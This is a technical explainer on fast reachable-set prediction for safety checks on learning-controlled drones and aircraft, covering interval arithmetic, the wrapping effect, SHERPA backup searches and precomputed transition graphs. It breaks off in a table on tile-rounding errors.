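# Fast reachable-set prediction for real-time safety checks on flying vehicles

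## Why prediction speed limits what a flying vehicle can check

Reachable-set prediction calculates every state a vehicle could be in after a given action, when engineers know the vehicle's dynamics only approximately. A state is a list of numbers that describes the vehicle at one moment, such as its position, speed and orientation. Drones and aircraft with learning controllers can use this calculation as a safety check. The controller proposes an action, an onboard computer predicts all its possible outcomes, and the vehicle executes the action only if none of them is dangerous. Because the vehicle keeps moving during the check, prediction speed limits how many actions the controller can compare and how far ahead the computer can predict.

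These controllers need prediction because of how they learn. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. Because the reward comes after the action, a drone learning this way must hit a wall before it can learn to avoid walls. *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) describes how an aircraft controller with complete freedom to explore may fly into a fatal situation, while an overly cautious one may never learn its task, even when a reasonably safe way of doing it exists. The paper's method lets the controller explore but predicts the consequences of each action beforehand.

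### From one trajectory to a set of states

The prediction that requires the least computation is a single simulation with the best available model. It yields one trajectory, and the real vehicle will follow a slightly different one because of wind, wear or a wrong parameter. If the simulated path clears a wall by ten centimetres, the real vehicle may still hit it. Mannucci and colleagues point out that unless the model is perfect, avoiding danger depends on how precise the model is. A hundred simulations with random parameters would help somewhat, but they may still miss the worst case.

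A bounding model removes this weakness when its error has known limits. It returns a set of states that must contain the true next state if those limits hold. The reachable set is the set of all states the vehicle could be in, at a given time or over a given interval, under any allowed uncertainty. Computers can rarely store it exactly because it can have almost any shape. They store an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains the whole reachable set and usually some unreachable states too. A check that uses this larger set may reject a safe action, but it will not pass a dangerous one as long as the error limits hold.

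A fatal state is one that counts as failure, and Mannucci and colleagues include crashes, an empty battery and injury to a person. A lead-to-fatal state is not yet a failure, but every possible trajectory from it ends in a fatal state. For example, a drone flying straight at a wall at 1.2 m/s, with no time to turn and a maximum braking deceleration of 0.6 m/s², needs v²/(2a) = 1.2 m to stop. If it is one metre from the wall, it is still undamaged, but no command can prevent the crash. Onboard sensors can detect the wall, but a safety check has to predict the drone's possible trajectories to identify a lead-to-fatal state.

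The limits can change during flight. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), a drone in a cluttered space first plans conservatively because its uncertainty is large. As it learns its own dynamics, the predicted uncertainty shrinks and its path comes close to the optimal one. To benefit, the vehicle has to repeat its predictions with the new limits, so some of the computing has to happen during flight.

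### One interval step by hand

Interval arithmetic is the most direct way to build a bounding model. It replaces each uncertain number with a lower and an upper limit and calculates with those limits. Addition gives [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and subtraction gives [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the difference is smallest when the first number is smallest and the second is largest.

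Mannucci and colleagues simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose forward acceleration lies somewhere between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s². Suppose that it starts at position 0 with a speed of exactly 0.5 m/s and pitches forward, and that the computer predicts in steps of Δt = 0.5 s. The new speed is v + aΔt and the new position is x + vΔt + ½aΔt². The first step gives:

- speed: 0.5 + 0.5 × [0.24, 0.6] = [0.62, 0.80] m/s
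- position: 0.25 + 0.125 × [0.24, 0.6] = [0.28, 0.325] m

The second step starts from these intervals:

- speed: [0.62, 0.80] + [0.12, 0.30] = [0.74, 1.10] m/s
- position: [0.28, 0.325] + [0.31, 0.40] + [0.03, 0.075] = [0.62, 0.80] m

With a wall at 0.75 m, a single simulation using the middle acceleration, 0.42 m/s², makes the command look safe because it ends at 0.71 m. But if the drone actually accelerates at 0.6 m/s², its path extends to 0.80 m in the same time, so it hits the wall. The interval check covers this case and rejects the command.

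The two intervals form a box in the plane of position and speed, but the drone cannot reach every point in it. For example, no flight can end at the corner where position is 0.62 m and speed is 1.10 m/s, because the weak acceleration that takes the drone to 0.62 m brings its speed to only 0.74 m/s.

A collision check also needs the positions between two steps. Zhang (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, distinguishes an end enclosure, which contains all states at the final moment, from a full enclosure, which contains all states along the way. For the second half-second of this flight, the end enclosure of the position runs from 0.62 to 0.80 m and the full enclosure from 0.28 to 0.80 m, so only a check against the full enclosure would detect a thin obstacle at 0.5 m.

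Much of the growth in these intervals reflects real uncertainty about the vehicle's position, which better arithmetic cannot reduce. If the acceleration is constant but unknown, the possible positions spread over 0.18t² metres after t seconds, which is 0.18 m after one second, about 1.1 m after 2.5 seconds and 4.5 m after five. Only better knowledge of the acceleration can reduce this spread.

Interval arithmetic itself widens the bounds somewhat when a variable occurs twice in a formula. Suppose drag removes half of a drone's speed and the speed lies in [0.6, 0.8]. The true result is [0.3, 0.4]. A program that computes v − 0.5v as written gets [0.6, 0.8] − [0.3, 0.4] = [0.2, 0.5], which is three times as wide, because it subtracts the drag at the highest speed from the lowest speed, and vice versa. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase* (2022), a paper on Fourier transforms of uncertain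 signals, explains that this dependency problem arises because the rules treat every combination of values from two intervals as possible, even when one quantity determines the other.

### The wrapping effect

Boxes make the computed set grow further when a prediction runs over many steps. The program encloses the set in a box after each step and starts the next step from the whole box, including its unreachable corners. The resulting growth is called the wrapping effect. According to *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022), the computed set may grow exponentially with the number of steps while the true set stays small.

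Zhang works through a classical example by Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval analysis. Every state moves in a circle around the origin, so a square of starting states rotates without changing size. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The program keeps only the box, so the next turn enlarges it by √2 again. After four turns, the sides are four times too long and the area is sixteen times too large. After eight turns, a full revolution, the box around a square with sides of 0.1 has sides of 1.6.

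Shorter steps make the result looser here. A turn by an angle θ multiplies the side of the enclosing square by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is about 1.31 for 22.5 degrees. Sixteen such steps complete a revolution and enlarge the side about 72 times, whereas eight steps of 45 degrees take half the work and enlarge it 16 times. The same problem can affect flying vehicles because oscillations, such as the pitching of an aircraft after an elevator movement, also trace loops when one state variable is plotted against another.

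Revol gives an example in which the box becomes useless within a few steps. In a small digital filter, each new value equals 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus an input. The subtraction keeps the true values stable, and they settle around 14. But interval widths add even when the values are subtracted, so the width passes 117 after ten steps and 320,000 after twenty.

Programmers can reduce the wrapping effect by letting the box turn with the set. Rudolf Lohner's method does this by recomputing a rotated coordinate system at every step. In Zhang's test with the turning square, a solver of this type needed 85 small boxes to cover the set both at the start and after a full revolution. But recomputing the coordinate system requires more computation. Revol estimates that, for a system with d state variables, Lohner's method takes on the order of d³ operations per step,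 compared with d² for a coordinate system computed once and reused. Zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can be oriented more freely than a box, are another way to preserve direction.

### How many candidates fit into one decision period

A candidate command is an action, or a short sequence of actions, that the computer checks before the vehicle may execute it. All checks have to finish within the decision period, the time between two successive choices of action. Call this period T. Sensing, state estimation and the final choice take up an overhead o, which leaves T − o for prediction. With M parallel workers, such as processor cores, the available computing time is M(T − o). A prediction of K steps at a cost of c per step uses K c of it. The number of candidates is therefore

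N = floor(M(T − o)/(K c)),

where floor means rounding down to a whole number. The table shows how N responds to each quantity.

| T (ms) | o (ms) | K | M | c (ms) | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Making each step ten times faster allows ten times as many candidates. Halving the decision period cuts the number of candidates by more than half, because the overhead stays the same. Parallel workers raise the count but do not shorten any single prediction, because its steps must run in sequence. K c must therefore stay below T − o regardless of the number of processors. The formula also assumes that the work divides evenly among the workers. If each prediction must run entirely on one worker, the count can be lower by up to M − 1.

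Eight candidates cover only a small fraction of the possible manoeuvres. Mannucci and colleagues' quadrotor has five actions (pitch forward, pitch back, turn left, turn right or do nothing), so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five steps. Even the budget of 80 covers less than 3% of them. Mannucci and colleagues considered only constant commands, which repeat one action throughout. This leaves five sequences of any given length, but it excludes manoeuvres that combine actions, such as a turn followed by braking.

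Some designs also require a backup for each candidate, a command sequence that would return the vehicle from its predicted set to states considered safe. The computer has to predict the effect of the backup too. If that takes another five steps, K doubles from five to ten, and the number of candidates the computer can check falls from eight to four. The number falls further if the computer has to search many sequences for a backup, as in SHERPA, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018).

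### The trade between speed, tightness and horizon

The formula counts checks but does not measure their quality. A designer can reduce the computation c needed for each check by using a looser set, such as one large box instead of many small ones. The looser set is still a valid over-approximation, but it intersects obstacles that the vehicle would miss, so the controller rejects some safe actions. In a narrow corridor it may reject all of them, so eighty loose checks can be less useful than eight tight ones that leave two commands available.

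Enclosing a vehicle's possible positions tightly can take a lot of computing time. A drone that turns at an uncertain rate may end up anywhere along an arc, and a single box around the arc includes the empty space inside the bend. Zhang covered a similar curve, a parabola, with many small boxes, using 213 at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at a tolerance of 0.02. On another test system, a tenfold stricter tolerance raised the run time from 0.27 to 3.8 seconds but shrank the widest side of the enclosure by only about 1%. Zhang's software solves general equations and has no flight deadline, so the ratios are more informative than the seconds. Judging by those ratios, extra computing time seems to tighten the enclosure a lot at first and very little later.

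Predicting further ahead, over a longer horizon, increases K and therefore takes more computation. A short horizon takes less computation but misses lead-to-fatal states. The drone that was one metre from the wall at 1.2 m/s covers at most 0.6 m in the next half-second if it holds its speed. A half-second check therefore finds no collision and passes the command, although the crash is already unavoidable.

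Mannucci and colleagues encountered this limit with a simulated aircraft flying at 300 ft/s. The aircraft had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude, and the longest candidate command lasted 0.5 seconds. Moving the elevator changes the altitude slowly, because it first changes the pitch rate, then the angle at which the wing meets the air, and then the flight path. In a typical run, the aircraft sank gently and the controller did not correct it, because every state within the next half-second was safe. Near the altitude limit, the longest commands became unsafe, then the shorter ones, and at about 13.5 seconds no safe candidate remained. The controller then picked actions at random and soon failed. Most runs ended in failure.

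Predicted sets widen with time, so looking further ahead does not solve the problem by itself. If the quadrotor in the worked example can brake only at its lowest acceleration, 0.24 m/s², it needs five seconds to stop from 1.2 m/s. Over those five seconds, uncertain acceleration alone spreads its possible positions over 4.5 m, nearly half the width of the 10 m room in which Mannucci and colleagues flew it. Wrapping would widen the spread further. A long horizon is useful only with tight sets, and both take computing time that could be used to check more candidates. In Zhang's timings for one test system, doubling the horizon raised the run time from 0.15 to 2.4 seconds, because the solver had to divide the starting set into 56 boxes instead of 10.

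### Where the vehicle is when the check ends

A drone keeps moving while its computer runs a safety check. At 10 m/s, it travels 1 m during a 100 ms check. If the computer predicts a left turn from the drone's position at the start of the check, the real turn begins 1 m further on. The predicted set then describes a manoeuvre the drone never flies, and may miss its true state even if the set is perfectly tight.

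The check has to start from the state the vehicle will be in when the check finishes. The computer first predicts the effect of the current command over the next 100 ms and uses the result as the starting set for every candidate. If the drone's acceleration may differ from the expected value by up to 2 m/s² in either direction, this set includes positions within 1 cm of a point 1 m ahead and speeds within 0.2 m/s of the expected speed. Measurement error widens the set further.

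If the computing time varies, the starting time of the prediction is uncertain unless the computer holds each answer until a fixed deadline. Without that deadline, the starting set must cover every possible finishing time. If a check may finish 80 to 100 ms after the measurement, the set must include all positions from 0.8 to 1.0 m ahead, a far larger uncertainty than the centimetre from acceleration.

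A drone needs more distance to stop for an obstacle that appears during flight than for one already on the map. The obstacle may appear just after a measurement, so almost a full decision period passes before the next measurement, and another passes before the check ends. At 10 m/s, the drone flies up to 2 m in that time, then needs another 10 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². A shorter decision period reduces the 2 m but leaves time to check fewer candidates.

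### Sampling time and model uncertainty

A vehicle that starts with a poor model must also gather enough data before it drifts into danger. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) prove how short the time between measurements must be in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*. Their method checks a current rate of change rather than predicting reachable sets, but the link between time and uncertainty is the same.

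The method relies on a control barrier function, h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The vehicle stays inside if h never falls faster than a permitted rate α(h), which drops to zero at the edge. How fast h changes depends on unknown dynamics, so a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns an estimate together with its uncertainty, supplies lower and upper limits for that rate. If any control inputs meet the condition even at the lower limit, with a margin of ε/2, the vehicle applies the one closest to its ordinary controller's choice. When the uncertainty is too large for any input to qualify, the vehicle explores by applying the input with the highest upper limit for one sampling time Δt, measuring the response and updating the model.

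Capone and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ, if

Δt < ε/(2 L_α L_h L_ẋ ΔN_max).

Here ε is the margin by which the best input would meet the condition if the dynamics were known. L_ẋ is a known limit on how fast the state can change, and L_h and L_α limit how steeply h and α vary. ΔN_max is a number of measurements large enough to make the model usable everywhere in the safe set. The published theorem has the inequality reversed and omits the factor 2, but its proof requires the form given here.

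The vehicle must use up a margin of ε/2 before it can leave the safe set. That margin shrinks by at most L_α L_h L_ẋ per second, so the vehicle takes some minimum time to reach the edge, and ΔN_max measurements must fit into that time. Greater model uncertainty raises ΔN_max and so shortens the permitted sampling time. A smaller margin shortens it both by leaving less time and by raising ΔN_max, which grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Halving the margin therefore requires sampling at least eight times as often. Designers can gain time by restricting the control inputs so that the state changes more slowly.

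The conditions are demanding. The designer must know a valid barrier function and all the limits in the formula, the vehicle must start well inside the safe set, and the true dynamics must belong to a class of functions that matches the Gaussian process. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) presents an earlier form of the method, which also divides the remaining margin by the maximum speed and the number of measurements. The paper acknowledges that the theoretical constants can make that number very conservative.

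Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The controller was given part of the quadrotor's dynamics but not the effect of its control inputs, and after about two seconds it could find safe inputs without further exploration. The sampling time was 10⁻⁵ seconds, ten thousand times shorter than a decision period of 100 ms. Between two samples, a real drone would also have to update the Gaussian process, whose central matrix gains a row and a column with every measurement. At lower sampling frequencies some runs failed, though fewer than with random exploratory inputs. Capone and colleagues suggest that designers put particular effort into updating the model as fast as possible when a vehicle cannot sample quickly.

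## SHERPA: searching for a way back with interval predictions

The Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm (SHERPA) lets a vehicle try a new action only after finding a backup, which is a command sequence that would return the vehicle close to a state it has already visited. This protects against lead-to-fatal states, from which the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash. For example, if a drone can still return to the middle of a room where it has flown safely before, it can still avoid hitting a wall.

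Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *SHERPA* (2015). In 2018, Mannucci and colleagues presented it together with OptiSHERPA, a variant for vehicles whose dynamics are too complex for the original search. In *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics* (2021), De Buysscher combined SHERPA with a model that a simulated drone learns as it flies, and reported the computation time.

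### What the vehicle must know and sense

Some earlier methods for safe learning need a controller already known to be safe, or a function that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Mannucci and colleagues point out that the backup search needs neither. It needs a bounding model, and the vehicle must start in a state where its sensors perceive no danger.

The vehicle has no advance information about which states are fatal, but it has what Mannucci and colleagues call risk perception, a yes-or-no warning that a fatal state lies within a known range. If a drone's sensor detects walls up to 2.5 m away and gives no warning, every position within 2.5 m is free, and SHERPA can add these positions to its set of known safe states. A warning means that danger is near but does not indicate its direction.

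The known safe set grows as the vehicle explores, and SHERPA relies on old entries as much as on new ones. It therefore requires that the fatal states don't change. If a person walks into a part of the room that the drone found empty a minute ago, the stored set is no longer correct.

### One decision from proposal to execution

A single decision runs as follows:

1. The sensor checks for danger. If it gives no warning, SHERPA adds the surrounding states to the known safe set.
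2. The controller proposes an action, and the bounding model predicts the arrival set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later. If any part of this set lies outside the known safe set, the controller has to propose another action.
3. SHERPA generates random command sequences and predicts where each would take the vehicle from the arrival set.
4. If one of them qualifies as a backup, the vehicle executes the proposed action and SHERPA stores the backup. If none does, the controller proposes another action.
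5. If the controller reaches a limit on the number of attempts, the vehicle flies a backup that SHERPA stored earlier.

The stored backup sequence still applies because SHERPA tested it from the whole arrival set of the previous action. If the bounding model is correct, the vehicle is now in that set, so the sequence should bring it back.

Under the 2018 definitions, which De Buysscher reprints, a sequence qualifies if every predicted set along the way lies inside the known safe set and the last one lies close to a visited state. An equilibrium, a state in which the vehicle can remain, such as hovering, is also an acceptable destination. An accompanying diagram shows three attempts from the same state. SHERPA rejects one path because it crosses unknown territory and another because it ends too far from any visited state, although it stays in safe territory. It accepts the third, which stays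 in safe territory and ends near an earlier position.

### How close the vehicle must return

If a vehicle could return to exactly the same state, it could fly the same loop forever by repeating the commands that took it away and then the backup. But an interval prediction ends in a set of states, so the vehicle can only count on arriving near the original state. Mannucci and colleagues prove that the vehicle can continue safely if it arrives within some distance of that state, assuming that a small deviation requires only a small correction to the commands. Their theorem does not give this distance, and they acknowledge that this limits its practical use.

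The designer therefore chooses the permitted distance by experience. Each newly visited state receives a threshold for every state variable, such as a few degrees of roll. All existing thresholds then shrink at every time step by a factor η. For a vehicle with one control input u,

η = (1 − |u − c|/r)^λ,

where c is the middle of the input's range, r is half the width of the range, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the designer. With several inputs, η is the geometric mean of their individual factors.

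The thresholds shrink faster when the vehicle uses strong commands, because a vehicle close to its control limits has little control left for corrections. With λ = 0.1 and a command halfway between the middle and the limit, the thresholds halve in ten steps. At 90% of the way to the limit, they fall to a tenth in the same time. A command at the limit gives η = 0 and rules out every earlier state as a destination, although equilibria remain available.

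This choice affects how much the check can guarantee, because the interval prediction covers the flight only up to the end of the backup. Whether the vehicle can continue from there depends on a threshold that no calculation has shown to be small enough.

### A backup calculated by hand

After pitching forward for half a second from 0.5 m/s, the quadrotor in the earlier worked example has a speed in [0.62, 0.80] m/s. Suppose that it can brake with the same range of accelerations, 0.24 to 0.6 m/s², and that its backup is to slow down to a hover. Each half-second of braking reduces the speed by between 0.12 and 0.30 m/s:

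- after one step: [0.32, 0.68] m/s
- after two steps: [0.02, 0.56] m/s
- after three steps: [−0.28, 0.44] m/s
- after four steps: [−0.58, 0.32] m/s

Negative values mean the drone is flying backwards. Three braking steps bring the whole interval closest to zero. If the closeness threshold is ±0.5 m/s, SHERPA accepts this backup, provided the known safe set extends at least 1.26 m ahead, the furthest the drone could travel. If the threshold is ±0.3 m/s, no number of braking steps brings the whole interval within it. Braking for longer does not help, because the interval widens by 0.18 m/s with every step.

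But the drone may well be able to return. If its acceleration is unknown but constant, and the same in both directions, the first half-second of braking cancels the half-second of pitching forward. The remaining second of braking reduces the original 0.5 m/s by between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s, so the final speed lies in [−0.10, 0.26] m/s, within the ±0.3 m/s threshold. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range because it allows the acceleration to take a different value at every step.

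Mannucci and colleagues suggest choosing the backup's length so that the final interval is about as large as the range of the vehicle's risk perception.

### The cost of searching at random

SHERPA's search multiplies the number of predictions. Suppose the controller proposes five actions in turn and SHERPA tries 20 backups of five steps for each. The backups alone need 5 × 20 × 5 = 500 set predictions, which take 100 ms at 0.2 ms each. That is the whole decision period in the earlier budget example, which left only 80 ms for prediction after sensing and other overhead.

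The search can stop as soon as it finds a backup, and it can stop checking a path once that path leaves the known safe set, so the average decision takes less time. But the computer has to reserve enough time for the worst case, in which every sequence fails at its last step.

The number of attempts needed depends on the share p of possible sequences that work. If sequences are drawn independently at random, the probability of finding at least one that works in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows this probability for a single action and the time N five-step backups take.

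| Share that qualifies | 5 attempts (5 ms) | 20 attempts (20 ms) | 100 attempts (100 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If 5% of candidate sequences are working backups, 20 attempts fail to find one in 36% of cases. Checking five actions within the available 80 ms limits the search to 15 attempts per action, which lowers the probability of finding a backup from 64% to 54%. Parallel processors help because the computer can test each sequence independently.

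Trying every sequence would remove chance from the search but take much longer. The quadrotor has 3,125 possible five-step sequences. Many begin the same way, so the computer can reuse early predictions, but checking every possible backup for one proposed action still takes 3,905 predictions, or almost 0.8 seconds. A hundred random attempts take at most 500 predictions and, if 5% of the sequences qualify as backups, find one 99% of the time.

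### Why a missed backup makes the vehicle timid

If SHERPA's search misses a backup, the vehicle rejects an action it could have tried. The failed search does not make it accept a dangerous action, because every backup has to pass the same check, however the computer found it.

These rejections affect bold manoeuvres more than gentle ones. After a gentle manoeuvre, the vehicle is still close to familiar states, so many sequences may bring it back, while perhaps only a few do after a bold one. If 20% of the sequences work for the gentle manoeuvre and 1% for the bold one, 20 attempts find a backup 99% of the time for the first and 18% for the second. The search will therefore usually reject the bold manoeuvre, even though it also has a safe way back. Mannucci and colleagues see some caution as an advantage of the method, because it discards extreme commands that would carry the vehicle away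 from familiar states. With a short search, however, the amount of caution also depends on the speed of the computer.

If the search fails for every action, the vehicle uses an older backup and returns to a region it has already explored. It remains safe as long as the model and the closeness threshold are adequate, but it learns little new. If few sequences work in that region either, the next search is likely to fail too.

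### Why an aircraft needed OptiSHERPA

Mannucci and colleagues tested SHERPA in simulation, where it kept a simplified quadrotor out of the dangerous states. So the method can work when a vehicle responds quickly to its commands, but the simulation does not establish that a real drone's onboard computer could finish the search in time.

SHERPA was not sufficient for controlling an aircraft's altitude. The aircraft that Mannucci and colleagues simulated in 2016 changes altitude slowly in response to control inputs, which may explain why. In a 2-degree descent, it loses about 5 ft every half-second. If the model's elevator coefficients apply to degrees of deflection, as their size suggests, holding the largest available deflection for half a second recovers only about 0.15 ft of this. Levelling off takes about a second, during which the aircraft sinks almost 8 ft. The pitch rate and the angle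 of attack then have to settle before the aircraft reaches an equilibrium.

Random sequences are poorly suited to this task. The model has four elevator positions and a time step of 0.1 seconds, so there are about a million possible one-second sequences. In most of them, upward and downward deflections largely cancel out. A useful backup has to hold the elevator in one direction and then ease it back, while the predicted intervals keep widening.

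OptiSHERPA handles such systems by scoring each command with safety metrics. Mannucci and colleagues had already replaced the backup search with metrics on a tiled state space in 2016, partly to reduce the computing load. A metric can identify the best available command even when no short sequence completes the return. However, that command may still be bad, so a high rank is weaker evidence of safety than a complete backup. Mannucci and colleagues report that OptiSHERPA can safely handle systems too complex for SHERPA, and they demonstrated it on a simulated altitude control task.

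### Learning the interval model during flight

SHERPA normally needs its bounding model before the first flight. The method in Pollack's *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control* (2019) had the same requirement. It used curriculum learning, in which a controller masters a series of increasingly difficult tasks. De Buysscher wanted to use the method on a vehicle with unknown dynamics, so he extended it with a program that estimates the model while the controller learns.

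The program assumes a linear model,

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k,

where x_k is the state at step k, u_k is the control input, and A and B are tables of numbers that describe how each of them affects the next state. The program records states and inputs, then uses least squares to choose the numbers in A and B that make the sum of the squared prediction errors as small as possible. The remaining errors determine how uncertain each number is. SHERPA treats each one as an interval and predicts the next state with interval arithmetic. To multiply two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], it calculates ac, ad, bc and bd and keeps the smallest and largest results.

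This removes the need for a model in advance but weakens the guarantee. The remaining errors cover only the measurements taken so far, and future errors may be larger. An interval based on these past errors therefore only estimates the limits, while a bounding model requires limits that always hold.

The vehicle also has no protection until the program has collected enough data for its first estimate. In a simulated chain of three masses connected by springs and dampers, collecting that data took 5.8 seconds. De Buysscher acknowledges that the system could enter a fatal state before SHERPA became active.

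### How 1% uncertainty spreads

De Buysscher tested how quickly such predictions widen by simulating an oscillating system with no control input. When every number in the model was uncertain by 1%, the middle of the predicted interval followed the true motion for about half a second, then deviated drastically. With 0.01% uncertainty, the prediction followed the true motion much more closely.

A simpler system shows how the error builds up. Suppose a quantity stays at 1, but the model multiplies it at each step by a number known only to within 1%. After 100 steps, the predicted interval runs from 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 to 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70. If the number is known to within 0.01%, the interval runs only from 0.99 to 1.01.

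The interval also becomes lopsided, because repeated growth adds more than repeated shrinkage removes. In the 1% case, its midpoint has moved to 1.54, although the true value is still 1. The midpoint of a wide interval is therefore a poor estimate of the vehicle's state.

The number of steps matters as much as the uncertainty. After five steps, the 1% model in this example gives an interval from 0.95 to 1.05, which may be tight enough for a short backup. But if the time step is 0.01 seconds, five steps cover only 0.05 seconds. A one-second backup needs 100 steps and produces the much wider interval.

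### Three hours of computing for 40 seconds of flight

De Buysscher then applied the method to a simulated quadrotor, using a linear model valid close to hovering. He defined roll and pitch angles beyond 30 degrees as fatal. When the controller learned to control roll, a backup had to bring the roll angle within 5 degrees of a visited value and the roll rate within 7.5 degrees per second. The drone's target values also had to match an earlier situation to within a set limit.

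De Buysscher also changed how SHERPA generates its backups. The original algorithm chooses a series of random actions. His version usually starts from the controller's current policy, the rule that converts each state into a command, and randomly alters its parameters. Otherwise, it generates an entirely random policy. For the quadrotor, he kept a log of backup policies that SHERPA had used before, because safe ones were rare.

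With SHERPA active, the drone stayed within the 30-degree limits throughout the roll and pitch lessons, but it exceeded them in both lessons without SHERPA. This supports using a safety check during learning. However, both the drone and its learned model were linear, and a real quadrotor would not behave linearly at large angles.

The safety check also interfered with learning. The program needs varied commands to learn how a vehicle responds, so De Buysscher added a random signal to the controller's output. SHERPA removed this signal whenever it replaced a command with a backup. The model then became more uncertain, which widened its predictions and made backups harder to find. As a result, SHERPA intervened more often and removed more of the signal. De Buysscher suggests including the random signal in the predictions as an additional uncertainty, so that SHERPA can approve commands that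 contain it.

The search became much harder when the controller learned pitch as well as roll, because a backup had to match six more variables. If each of these matches half the time, independently of the others, the share of successful backups falls by a factor of 64. A share of 5%, for example, would fall to about 0.08%, and the computer would need about 5,900 attempts instead of 90 for a 99% chance of finding a successful one.

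De Buysscher's simulation of this lesson covered 40 seconds of flight and took more than three hours on a 2013 laptop, over 270 times as long as the flight. That time includes the learning, the simulation and the backup search, and a newer computer would be faster. He concluded that learning with SHERPA could not run in real time on conventional computers, and certainly not on board a drone. He recommended OptiSHERPA because it requires less computation.

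## The Delft transition graph: computing predictions before flight

SHERPA's random search must run during flight and takes an unpredictable amount of time. In 2016, Mannucci and colleagues presented a method that does most of the prediction before take-off. It divides all possible states into small cells, calculates once where each action could lead from each cell, and stores the results in a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. During flight, the computer looks up these results and scores a fixed list of commands instead of searching for a backup, so it evaluates about the same number at every step.

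### Building the graph

Mannucci and colleagues call the cells tiles. Each tile covers a small range of every state variable. Their simplified quadrotor has five variables: two position coordinates, speed, heading and a pitch setting. They divide each of the first four into 20 equal intervals, and the pitch has three settings (forward, neutral and back), which makes 20⁴ × 3 = 480,000 tiles. In a 10 m room, with speeds between −1.2 and 1.2 m/s, a tile measures 0.5 m by 0.5 m in position, 0.12 m/s in speed and 18 degrees in heading.

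For each tile and each of the five actions, the program then uses the bounding model to compute the set of possible next states. It draws an edge, labelled with the action, from the starting tile to every tile that this set touches. Because the drone's acceleration and turning rate are uncertain, one action usually leads to several tiles. If any part of the set lies outside the range that the tiles cover, the program draws no edge for that action, and the action is unavailable from that tile.

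The graph's missing edges give the vehicle information about walls that it should get only from its sensors. The tiles end where the room ends, so the graph already excludes actions that might cross a wall. In a room of unknown shape, the tiles would have to extend beyond the walls, and the vehicle could detect the walls only with its sensors.

Building the quadrotor's graph takes 480,000 × 5 = 2.4 million set predictions. At 0.2 ms each, the time assumed in the earlier budget example, this would take eight minutes. The tiles are equal in size, which simplifies the work because a given change in speed always moves the drone by the same number of tiles. If the program stores only the lowest and highest tile number for each variable, at one byte per number, the graph occupies about 24 MB.

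Memory limits the method to simple models. A fuller quadrotor model has 12 state variables, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate in three dimensions. Dividing each into 20 intervals would produce 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, tiles. The graph also fixes the uncertainty at its value before take-off, so using tighter limits learned during flight requires rebuilding the graph.

### Following edges during flight

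To predict the effect of a command, the computer finds the tile that contains the current state and follows the edges for the first action. From every tile it reaches, it follows the edges for the second action, and it repeats this for each remaining action in the command. The tiles reached after the last action are the predicted set. If an edge is missing, the computer discards the command.

Mannucci and colleagues considered only constant commands that last three, four or five steps. Slow variables hardly respond in fewer than three steps, while longer predictions spread over more tiles, which makes them less useful. Mixing actions within such a short time would also blur the effect of each one. The quadrotor has five actions and three permitted lengths, which gives 15 candidate commands. The paper's formula gives 10 because it multiplies the number of actions by the longest length minus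 the shortest, which leaves out one of the three lengths.

Computing a five-step prediction also produces the three-step and four-step sets. The computer can therefore evaluate all 15 candidates with 25 one-step predictions, instead of the 60 needed to compute each candidate from scratch.

The vehicle executes only the first action of the best command, observes its new state and repeats the procedure. This resembles model predictive control, a standard technique in which a controller plans several steps ahead, executes the first and then plans again.

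### What rounding to whole tiles costs

Following edges is fast because the computer handles whole tiles, but the graph doesn't record where in a tile the vehicle was. If the drone pitches forward for half a second, its speed rises by 0.12 to 0.30 m/s, or 1 to 2.5 tiles. The graph has to round outwards, so the tile number rises by 1 to 3. After three steps, the graph gives a rise of 3 to 9 tiles, while the true range is 3 to 7.5. Rounding once at the end would give 3 to 8, so the extra tile comes from rounding at every step, which is a form of the wrapping effect.

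Rounding affects some variables much more than others. The table shows the change over three steps, counting only the rounding of the variable itself. The last row is for the aircraft that Mannucci and colleagues also simulated, using altitude tiles of 6.4 ft and steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Motion | Tiles per step | True change | Change in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed while pitched forward | 1 to 2.5 | 0.36 to 0.90 m/s | 0.36 to 1.08 m/s |
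| Heading in a turn | 1.25 to 1.67 | 67.5 to 90° | 54 to 108° |
| Position at a steady 0.5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.75 m | 0 to 1.5 m |
| Altitude in a 2-degree descent | 0.16 | 3 ft | 0 to 19 ft |

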